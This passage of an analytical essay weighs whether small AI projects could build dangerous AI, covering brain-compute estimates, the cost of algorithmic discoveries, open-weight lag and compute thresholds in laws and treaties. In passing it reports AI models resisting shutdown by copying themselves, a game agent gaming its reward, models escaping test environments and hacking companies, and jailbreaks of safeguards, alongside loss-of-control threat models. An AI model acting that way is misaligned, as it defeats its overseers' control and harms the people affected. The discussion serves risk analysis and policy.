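Byrnes uses the lower number of synapses, because the higher one seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk. He also thinks one FLOP per spike is enough, since much of what a synapse does may be simple logic. His estimate is therefore 10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^14 FLOP per second. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, or 83% as much.

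Byrnes thinks even 10^14 is generous, because it is the computation needed to imitate the brain's cells, and a programmer who understood the algorithm wouldn't need to imitate them. A laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. Similarly, one programmer's attempt at a perfect imitation of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, needed a PC with a clock about a thousand times faster than the console's, while rougher imitations played the same games on ordinary PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that understanding the brain would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 100, but he doesn't justify this number.

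Memory is a weaker point in the estimate. Graphics cards calculate much faster than they can fetch data, while the brain stores information in the same synapses that do the computing. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain holds only about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised this to as much as 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. At 100 gigabytes, the information would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed, and the card would need a tenth of a second to read it once. Jacob Cannell, who has made his own comparisons between brains and chips, thinks memory constraints mean training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards.

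Byrnes still gives a 75% chance that a high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, about three years after the method became widely known. The 108 people who had answered a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 3,600 of the same graphics cards. Byrnes suspects that they were imagining today's methods on a larger scale. His biggest worry about his own estimate is that researchers might miss a principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with far more hardware.

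### The compute to train it

A project has to train a brain-like system before it can run it. If a person becomes a competent engineer at twenty, their brain has by then done only about twenty times as much computing as it will do in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, put the same ratio at several hundred million for AI like today's. Byrnes can't fully explain the difference, but if the brain's ratio carries over, anyone with the hardware to run a brain-like system could also train one.

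Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, which at 10^14 FLOP per second comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Other estimates are lower or higher:

| Estimate of training compute for a brain-like system | FLOP | Time on eight H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ten H100s for two weeks, roughly what Byrnes expects | 5 × 10^21 | 18 days |
| A thousandth of GPT-4's training, Byrnes's comparison | 2 × 10^22 | 2.6 months |
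| Twenty years at 10^14 FLOP per second | 6 × 10^22 | 8 months |
| A human lifetime, from a comment on Byrnes's post | 3 × 10^23 | 3 years |
| Cotra's estimate for growing to adulthood | 10^24 | 10 years |

None of these exceeds 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit for a small project. According to the comment on Byrnes's post, 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. A university department could afford that.

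The result depends heavily on the numbers Byrnes chose from Carlsmith's ranges. At Carlsmith's upper end of 10^17 FLOP per second, twenty years of computation would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as GPT-4's training, and only a large company could pay for it. Byrnes says his guess comes largely from his opinions about what the brain computes. All these figures apply only if someone already has the brain's algorithm.

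### Would someone have found it already?

Byrnes argues that a far better method could be overlooked even though companies have spent billions of dollars on AI research. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in valuable technologies are rare, but says people sometimes miss simple ideas for a long time. For example, nobody put wheels on suitcases for decades after they could have. His other example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize for a proof. It was still unsolved in 2025, but Byrnes argues that the proof could still be simple, because many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them.

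The example is now out of date. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Lean proofs include details that a mathematician would skip, and someone may still find a short proof. But the first solution came from a language model at one of the largest AI companies, and it went well beyond what people already knew. This makes it harder to believe that learning from human text keeps these models close to human knowledge, though it doesn't show that a language model can build a company unaided.

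Another objection is that language models may already have much of what Byrnes is looking for. A commenter on his post cites Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, for the view that today's models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Brain cells can't run the training algorithm in the form programmers use, so researchers might not recognise it if the cortex used it. The commenter adds that several alternatives to the transformer have matched it without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. If so, the brain still proves that general intelligence is possible, but it is no longer evidence that a method needing much less compute remains to be found.

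Even if a new method is needed, it could come soon. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In a common version, if the last breakthrough was s years ago, the chance of waiting more than t years for the next is s / (s + t). The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For a change as big as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the 25% point is about five years away. These numbers are very rough because the rule's only input is the dates of past breakthroughs, and they give the chance that anyone makes the discovery, including a giant company.

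### Would the first version be small?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised what I think is the most damaging objection in a comment on Byrnes's post.

Greenblatt expects someone to have a worse version of the method before anyone can use it to train a superintelligence on a gaming card. That version might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, so it would first work on a very large cluster. More than a year before the gaming-card version, someone with such a cluster would probably have a system that automated much of AI research. Developers could also combine the early version with language models, making the change more gradual. Greenblatt points out that the core of a modern language model could be explained in a thirty-page guide, but developing it took many years of research.

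Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck held the method back. The bottleneck would have to let the method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one that would. If researchers got stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in about 100,000 papers on the brain. He also expects adding imitation to hinder a brain-like learner. A person who hears something confusing asks what it means, whereas a system trained to imitate learns to repeat it.

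Both sides cite the game of Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best, with less than three times as much computing, which looks like a sudden jump. Greenblatt thinks a single run exaggerates the speed. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computing if developers choose the best model size at each stage. Programs for chess and Go also took many years to pass through the human range.

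Another commenter argues that evolution also suggests gradual progress. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the commenter thinks the brain probably combines many separate inventions, perhaps twenty. A project that had found half of them would already have something that works, such as a very expensive AGI or one with the ability of an unskilled person. Someone else replied that copying a finished design is different from inventing it. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

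In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes looked for evidence in the history of language models. A new approach could take off suddenly if researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after finding it, but should take off slowly if efficiency comes from thousands of small discoveries. He reads the modest gains in core algorithms since the transformer as favouring the sudden case, though he calls such analogies weak evidence. They also support his reading less than they seem to, because the transformer's advantage depends on scale and the largest laboratories gained the most from it.

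Greenblatt's objection depends only on the first working version of a new method being inefficient, not on language models reaching superintelligence. Most technologies begin inefficiently, and Byrnes lists this possibility as his own biggest doubt. A small team could still be first if no large laboratory was trying the method, or if the method didn't run well on large clusters. Byrnes considers this plausible because far more people experiment on small clusters than on large ones.

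### What past discoveries cost

A small team also needs enough compute to find the method. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson (2025) describes a study of this with four colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab. They sorted past algorithmic advances into those that help even small models and those that help only with a lot of compute, then tested several on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters.

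Three advances that work at small scale together improved training as much as using about 3.5 times the compute would have. One keeps a network's internal values in a steady range, one represents word order, and one speeds up the attention calculation. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, did not improve training of the small model, although it became important in large ones. From published results, the team estimated that the largest compute-dependent advances were equivalent to using 10 to 50 times the compute, or more. Josephson estimates that such advances account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far, and concludes that access to a lot of compute is a significant advantage in research.

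Nearly all the advances the team classed as compute-dependent were the transformer and its derivatives, but the transformer may be misclassified. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it was several times more efficient than the older LSTM design even in tiny models. The advantage grew with scale, but a small team could have seen it in models that size.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured more directly how much compute it takes to discover a better method. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper.

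| Innovation | Year | What it does | FLOP in the original paper | Share of a month on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2016 | divides text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.1% |
| Transformer | 2017 | basic design of the network | 4 × 10^19 | 0.5% |
| AdamW | 2018 | updates the parameters | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.2% |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | rescales internal values | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.7% |
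| FlashAttention | 2022 | speeds up attention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 8% |

"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used one machine with eight chips to train all its models. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

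Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a limit on compute would have prevented. Limiting each developer to eight H100s would have prevented about half, and so would a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute. A laboratory with eight H100s could therefore have developed the other half. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The compute used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, though (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed almost no FLOP. The hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year. Performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the rise. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is the current upper limit for an entire small project, although the limit will have risen by then too.

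Published papers also leave out most failed experiments, and many leave out later checks that an idea holds up in large models. But the transformer took so little compute to develop that these omissions hardly matter. If its inventors had used a hundred times as much compute on failures as on the experiments they published, the total would still be about two weeks on eight H100s. Researchers with little compute would probably also run smaller experiments and stop the bad ones sooner.

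Every innovation in the sample also ended up in a language model. None replaced language models, so the sample can't show what finding a replacement would take. The totals don't capture the advantage that Forethought sees in large runs, where scale-dependent improvements are easier to notice. A small team needs better judgement, or luck, because it has to recognise the idea while its benefit is still small. The evidence suggests that a small team could have the resources to discover an important method, but it is much weaker on whether that team could turn the method into a dangerous system before anyone with more compute did.

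### Tiny models that solve puzzles

Some recent small models can do a lot because of their clever design. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3. It solves ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

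The model keeps three things in working memory: the question, its current answer, and a set of numbers that serves as a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad several times based on the question and the current answer, then uses the scratchpad to revise the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times, correcting earlier mistakes with the same small network instead of using a large one. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's ARC-AGI competition, the model scored 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the harder second version. The paper describing the model won first prize for best paper.

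This supports Byrnes on one point, since it shows that a different design with millions of parameters can do something people associate with reasoning. But later work makes the achievement look narrower. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes much of the score to information that identifies each puzzle and to heavy test-time compute, and much less to long chains of revision. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) adapted a trained model to new puzzles within the competition's 12-hour computing limit. This seemed to require changing the main network as well as the part that identifies each puzzle. Scores on the second test still reached only the low double digits. They often rose above 20% with 1,000 attempts per puzzle instead of two, so the model could sometimes produce a right answer without being able to pick it out.

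A tiny model like this can't read a sentence or plan a day's work. AlphaGo Zero showed that a small training run can produce superhuman play in one game, and the puzzle solver is a similar case. Byrnes's argument requires a system that needs little compute and can master an unfamiliar subject unaided, but these models need training on the type of puzzle they solve and further training to adapt to new ones.

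### New laboratories with other methods

Several well-funded startups are now looking for alternatives to language models. Transformer describes four approaches:

- Yann LeCun's AMI Labs wants AI that learns an abstract model of how the world works and uses it to plan. It has raised over $1 billion.
- Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, wants AI that learns from its own experience without imitating people. It raised over $1 billion in April 2026.
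- Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and a smaller company, Odyssey, build models that simulate visual environments. They have raised $1 billion and $310 million.
- Unreasonable Labs combines language models with explicit symbolic reasoning, and has raised $13.5 million.

These companies may have few people, but they can afford far more compute than a small project uses. Their funding gives a rough ceiling on how much. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million. At that price, $1 billion would buy 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than GPT-6 Astra's training used. Odyssey's $310 million would buy about 4 × 10^26, and Unreasonable Labs could buy 2 × 10^25, about as much as GPT-4's training used. The companies also have to pay for staff, data and experiments, so their training runs will be smaller than this. But a tenth of any of these budgets would still buy more than 10^24 FLOP.

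They also seem to need it. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, and Transformer expects them to need far more data to improve as much as language models did after GPT-2. This data, such as first-person video of everyday tasks, is harder to collect than text. Ineffable Intelligence is closer to what Byrnes has in mind, because Byrnes also expects AGI to learn without imitating people, but the company's funding suggests that its founder expects to need more computing power than a gaming card provides.

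If one of these methods did work, the resulting AI might be harder to make safe than a language model. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". A language model picks up roughly normal human values from the text it learns from, which gives developers a starting point they would lack with a system that learns only from rewards. In an early OpenAI experiment, an AI controlling a boat in a racing game learned to drive in circles because that scored more points than finishing the race.

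## Do small projects still matter if the largest laboratories get there first?

The laboratories with the most compute will probably reach each new ability first, unless a small team finds a method that needs far less compute. Someone who accepts the extinction argument could conclude that only those laboratories matter.

Suppose one of the largest laboratories builds the first system able to take over the world. If its developers can't control it, everyone may be dead before any small project has anything comparable. If they can control it, they have the most capable AI in the world, and they or their government could use it to find and stop anyone about to build an AI that can't be controlled. Either way, small projects would be too late to change the outcome.

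The recent record fits this argument. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model that has led its capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and never by less than four. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If no company in a country with about a tenth of the supply has taken the lead in that time, a project with a few hundred chips is unlikely to.

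### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

Training keeps getting cheaper, but this need not favour small projects, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They combine the effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms into one measure, compute investment efficiency, which is how good a model a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute.

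When training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Every developer, including the richest, also gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose a large laboratory trains its models with 10^27 FLOP, a mid-sized company with 10^26 and a small project with 10^24, and these budgets stay fixed. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for any ability tenfold each year, and that everyone gets them at once. The table shows how many FLOP each developer would need to get the same results with today's methods.

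| Years from now | Large laboratory | Mid-sized company | Small project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 10^28 | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| 3 | 10^30 | 10^29 | 10^27 |

Suppose ability X takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods and ability Y takes 10^30. The laboratory has X now, the company gets it in a year, and the small project gets it in three years. By then the laboratory has Y. In the study by Whitfill and colleagues, extra compute lengthened the tasks a model could do. If better methods have the same effect, then over those three years the small project goes from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take 24, while the laboratory goes from 24 hours to more than 500.

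In practice the gap may be wider. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest investors have raised their spending faster than everyone else and may discover methods they keep to themselves. But developers can also download or copy other people's models, which the example leaves out.

The gap between the largest laboratories and smaller developers would narrow if performance reached a ceiling. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, so spending more barely improved the results. Smaller developers can catch up in a field like that because the leaders have little left to gain.

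### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open-weight models in days, counting from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Some earlier flagship models had similar lags at release, such as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

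Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on its own index each day from January to May 2026, and the average was four months. Its method counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the average rises to six months. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter post from July, put the gap at perhaps three to five months.

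These figures probably make open models look better than they are, because their developers seem to tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions, but 8–10 months on those with private ones. The leading companies also withhold some of their strongest models, so open models are further behind the best existing models than they are behind the best ones on sale.

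The best open-weight models don't come from small projects either. According to Epoch AI's data, training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model scored 148 on Epoch's index, about the same as Grok 4, which came out six and a half months earlier and used roughly 86 times more compute. But Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with about eleven times Kimi's compute.

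A project that trains its own model on 10^24 FLOP would be much further behind. At Ho's rate of progress, tenfold a year, it would take about three years to match a 10^27 FLOP model. But a project that downloads the best open-weight model is only as many months behind as that model is. How far behind it is then depends less on its own budget than on what companies like Moonshot and Amazon release.

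Many of these models are too large for a home computer. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings that runs to October 2026, has no newer figure for consumer hardware. Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the lag on real work may be longer.

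Distillation helps followers stay close by letting them train on a stronger model's worked solutions without doing the research that made those solutions possible. It is hard to tell how much this helps, because companies rarely disclose where their training data came from. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of such solutions takes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or half of what the eight-chip laboratory can do in a month.

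Distillation alone is unlikely to put a follower in the lead, and a company can prevent distillation of its best model by keeping that model private. Pilz and colleagues describe selling access to a model as reversible because the seller can cut a customer off, but a model that the customer has already trained on the answers will keep working.

### Old abilities can still be dangerous

A model can be years behind the frontier and still be dangerous. If a level of ability is enough to take over an unprepared world, a small project's model that reaches it three years after the largest laboratories is still capable enough, unless somebody has used those years to prepare. By then the laboratories' models are far better, but that helps only if the laboratories can use them to protect people.

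Pilz and colleagues describe how an uncontrollable model could be used even if the leading laboratory is careful. A large laboratory realises that it has a model nobody could control, and doesn't deploy it. Training keeps getting cheaper, so more developers become able to build a similar model, until one of them builds and uses it. Because the first laboratory held back, the outcome in this case depends on the developers who come later.

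The number of developers matters even if each is fairly careful. If three leading laboratories each had a 5% chance of losing control of such a system, the chance that at least one did would be 14% (1 − 0.95^3). If a hundred followers each had a 1% chance, the chance that at least one lost control would be 63% (1 − 0.99^100). The 5% and 1% are made up, and the calculation assumes the failures are independent. Developers who all relied on the same safety method would tend to succeed or fail together, and the second figure would then be lower.

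### Whether defenders can use the lead

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between when an AI ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should use that time to make society more resilient instead of trying to prevent the spread.

Cybersecurity has already tested this idea. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within about five months, Zhipu AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

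The buffer may be getting shorter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, got as far in this exercise as a closed model released almost seven months before it. On shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on well-protected organisations. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, later found that GLM-5.3's lag was at the upper end of AISI's range for GLM-5.2.

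Defenders who find a flaw during the buffer still have to get the repair to everyone who uses the software, and publishing the repair shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws behind them and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A defender who finds thousands of flaws early could therefore give attackers thousands of such opportunities if the updates go out slowly.

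Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defenses.

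Both of them discuss software, which people can at least repair. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed. The buffer is least reliable against loss of control, because using it well means trusting the most advanced AI available, which is a doubtful defence if nobody knows how to control advanced AI. A leader that slows down to work on safety also gives up some of its lead.

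### A released model cannot be recalled

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private.

Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it, which may take tens of thousands of chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen could hold the terabyte of parameters in a leading open-weight model. A laboratory with eight H100s would need five more or a compressed copy of the model. Running costs can also be low. AISI estimates that one attempt at its network exercise, using 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

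In the example of ability X, the small project needed three years of better methods to catch up. If the laboratory released its model, the small project would have the same ability in a day. Barnett thinks it could then become effectively impossible to stop people from running a dangerous model, because governments would have to find and control even very small clusters. If a developer shared the weights with only a limited group, the authorities might be able to intervene, but they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy.

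A future model might also copy itself to new computers and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report on possible government responses, which included setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics on the ground and trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop dangerous models at the training stage, when the number of clusters to watch is still manageable.

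### Loss of control and misuse

How much the spread of AI matters depends on what kind of catastrophe someone fears. In misuse, AI makes it easier for a person to do deliberate harm. That risk grows with the number of people who can get the tool, so a six-month lead for the largest laboratories only delays it. In loss of control, the AI itself takes power. A single system could be enough, and if the first one capable of it succeeds, nobody will build another.

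The total risk from loss of control can be written as:

chance of extinction = p + (1 − p) × q

The largest laboratories probably account for nearly all of the chance that the first systems capable of causing extinction do so. If those systems don't, a later one still might. That later risk includes the direct danger from small projects, along with the danger from later models at large laboratories.

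If the first systems have a 90% chance of causing extinction, and later systems have a 50% chance if the first ones don't, the total risk is 95%. Preventing every later catastrophe would then reduce the risk by only 5 percentage points. If the first systems' chance is 10% instead, the total is 55%, and later systems account for 45 points of it. People who are very pessimistic about the leading laboratories therefore have the least reason to worry about the direct danger from small projects, as long as those laboratories carry on. People who are optimistic about the first systems have more reason to worry about small projects, unless they also expect the leaders to stop everyone else.

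The first-arrival argument is therefore strong for someone who thinks the first dangerous system will probably kill everyone. It is much weaker for someone who worries about misuse, although misuse is also less likely to end in extinction. The argument also leaves out what small projects contribute to the large laboratories' systems, which could change how likely the first dangerous system is to kill everyone.

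### If the largest runs stopped

MIRI wants governments to agree to halt frontier development. If the halt worked, small projects and countries outside the agreement would replace the largest laboratories as the most likely to build the first dangerous system.

Suppose governments banned all training runs above 10^24 FLOP today. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, a project at that limit would match today's frontier in three years, partly by copying existing models. After that, it would have no stronger models to copy. If efficiency gains then slowed to threefold a year, the project would need a little over six more years to reach ability Y, or about nine in total. Without the ban, the large laboratory would reach Y in three years. In this example, the ban would delay Y by about six years, and the first system to have it would come from a run that counts as small today.

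That run might still belong to a very large company. A company with 100,000 H100s could do about a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP every month and learn from each one. If a halt limited only the size of individual runs, today's leaders would still be the most likely to find a better method. Barnett's plan therefore also restricts research that would make the limit less effective.

Developers could also try to split a forbidden training run between many clusters, each too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett suggests lowering the permitted size, capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic from training split this way. Lowering the permitted size would mean tracking many more owners of small clusters, and a competent developer might be able to disguise the traffic.

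A country that refused to join the agreement could be a bigger problem than a hobbyist. According to figures in *The Epoch Brief*, about 18% of the world's AI computing power has gone to countries other than the US and China since 2022. A government with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about ten months at 40% utilisation. Whether any one country outside the agreement has enough chips for such a run therefore matters more than the total share of chips outside it.

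Barnett, writing for MIRI, would start with an agreement between the US and China, who would each bring in their allies. Barnett thinks the two could use diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, to deal with a few countries that refused to join. In extreme cases they might have to disrupt another country's AI development militarily, as in the most extreme efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Barnett expects leaders worried enough to halt their own AI development would be willing to follow through. This is more plausible if the target is a small country with one known data centre than if it is a nuclear power, because attacking a nuclear power could start the kind of war that the agreement's members would also want to avoid.

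Even this would not work if the countries outside the agreement had too many untracked chips. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile them. Barnett therefore recommends measures to take before any halt, such as keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power remotely instead of owning chips. Researchers could also move to a country outside the agreement. But relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if a country began recruiting them.

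## Where do laws and treaty proposals draw the line, and why there?

The laws now in force on advanced AI place almost no requirements on small projects. But a draft treaty from MIRI would require approval for some training runs a hundred thousand times smaller than today's largest. The table compares the main laws and proposals as of early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it covers | Main duties | Smaller developers |
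|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Lighter duties for other general-purpose models |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked | Models above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | Tell the government about training plans and safety tests | No reporting |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | Nothing below 10^26, fewer duties below the revenue limit |
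| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | Same compute and revenue limits as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Mostly exempt |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Developers of the most advanced models, in tiers by size | Risk plans, independent audits, incident reports | Fewer duties in lower tiers |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Advanced models | Get approval before release | Exempt unless their models count as advanced |
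| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Frontier models | Meet federal safety standards, let government evaluators in | Exempt unless their models count as frontier |
| SB 27 (California) | Bill, introduced 8 December | Companies that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP | Limit the compute used for research, delay internal use of new models | Exempt |
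| MIRI's draft treaty | Proposal | Training runs above 10^22 FLOP, clusters above 16 H100s, some research at any scale | Get approval above 10^22 FLOP, never exceed 10^24 | Free to train below 10^22 FLOP |

### Why lawmakers chose these lines

The EU treats compute as a sign that a model may match the most advanced ones. Its threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about half the compute used to train GPT-4. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that the model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission can also apply the duties for systemic-risk models to a model below the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) notes that the Commission can change the number without asking the full Parliament to approve a new law.

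California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by AEI, an American think tank. California's legislature said in SB 53 that models that are behind the frontier or made by smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. The law's exemption for small developers is therefore a judgement about present models, and leaves open whether small projects will stay safe.

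In Congress, the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted to protect the public without holding back American innovation. One of them, Scott Franklin, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have set uniform national standards so that rules would not vary by state. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two.

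*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) considers the SAFE AI Act the strictest of the three. It would let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or the resources used to develop them, and require meaningful human oversight. The agency could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for harm when their models take unintended actions against other people. Most of these measures would not start for 18 months. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, argues that companies currently write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Only the largest developers' models have done this, so her argument supports a rule for those developers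 but has little bearing on small projects.

A fixed compute threshold also means something different as training runs grow. A draft bill by Anthropic, circulating in Congress in October 2026, would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. The venture capitalist David Sacks objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that the threshold would cover relatively smaller projects each year. A run of 10^25 FLOP is now about a hundredth the size of the largest. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, it will be a thousandth in under a year and a half, and a project of that size would count as small.

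Someone worried about extinction cares about what a model can do, and better methods make a 10^25 FLOP model more capable each year. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, a model trained with that much compute two years from now would match today's largest. A compute threshold meant to stop a particular ability therefore has to fall over time, even though one meant to cover only the leading companies has to rise. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a global "pause button" for large training runs, would adjust the threshold using a broad set of tests. Regulators could lower it when a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model.

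### Regulating companies instead of models

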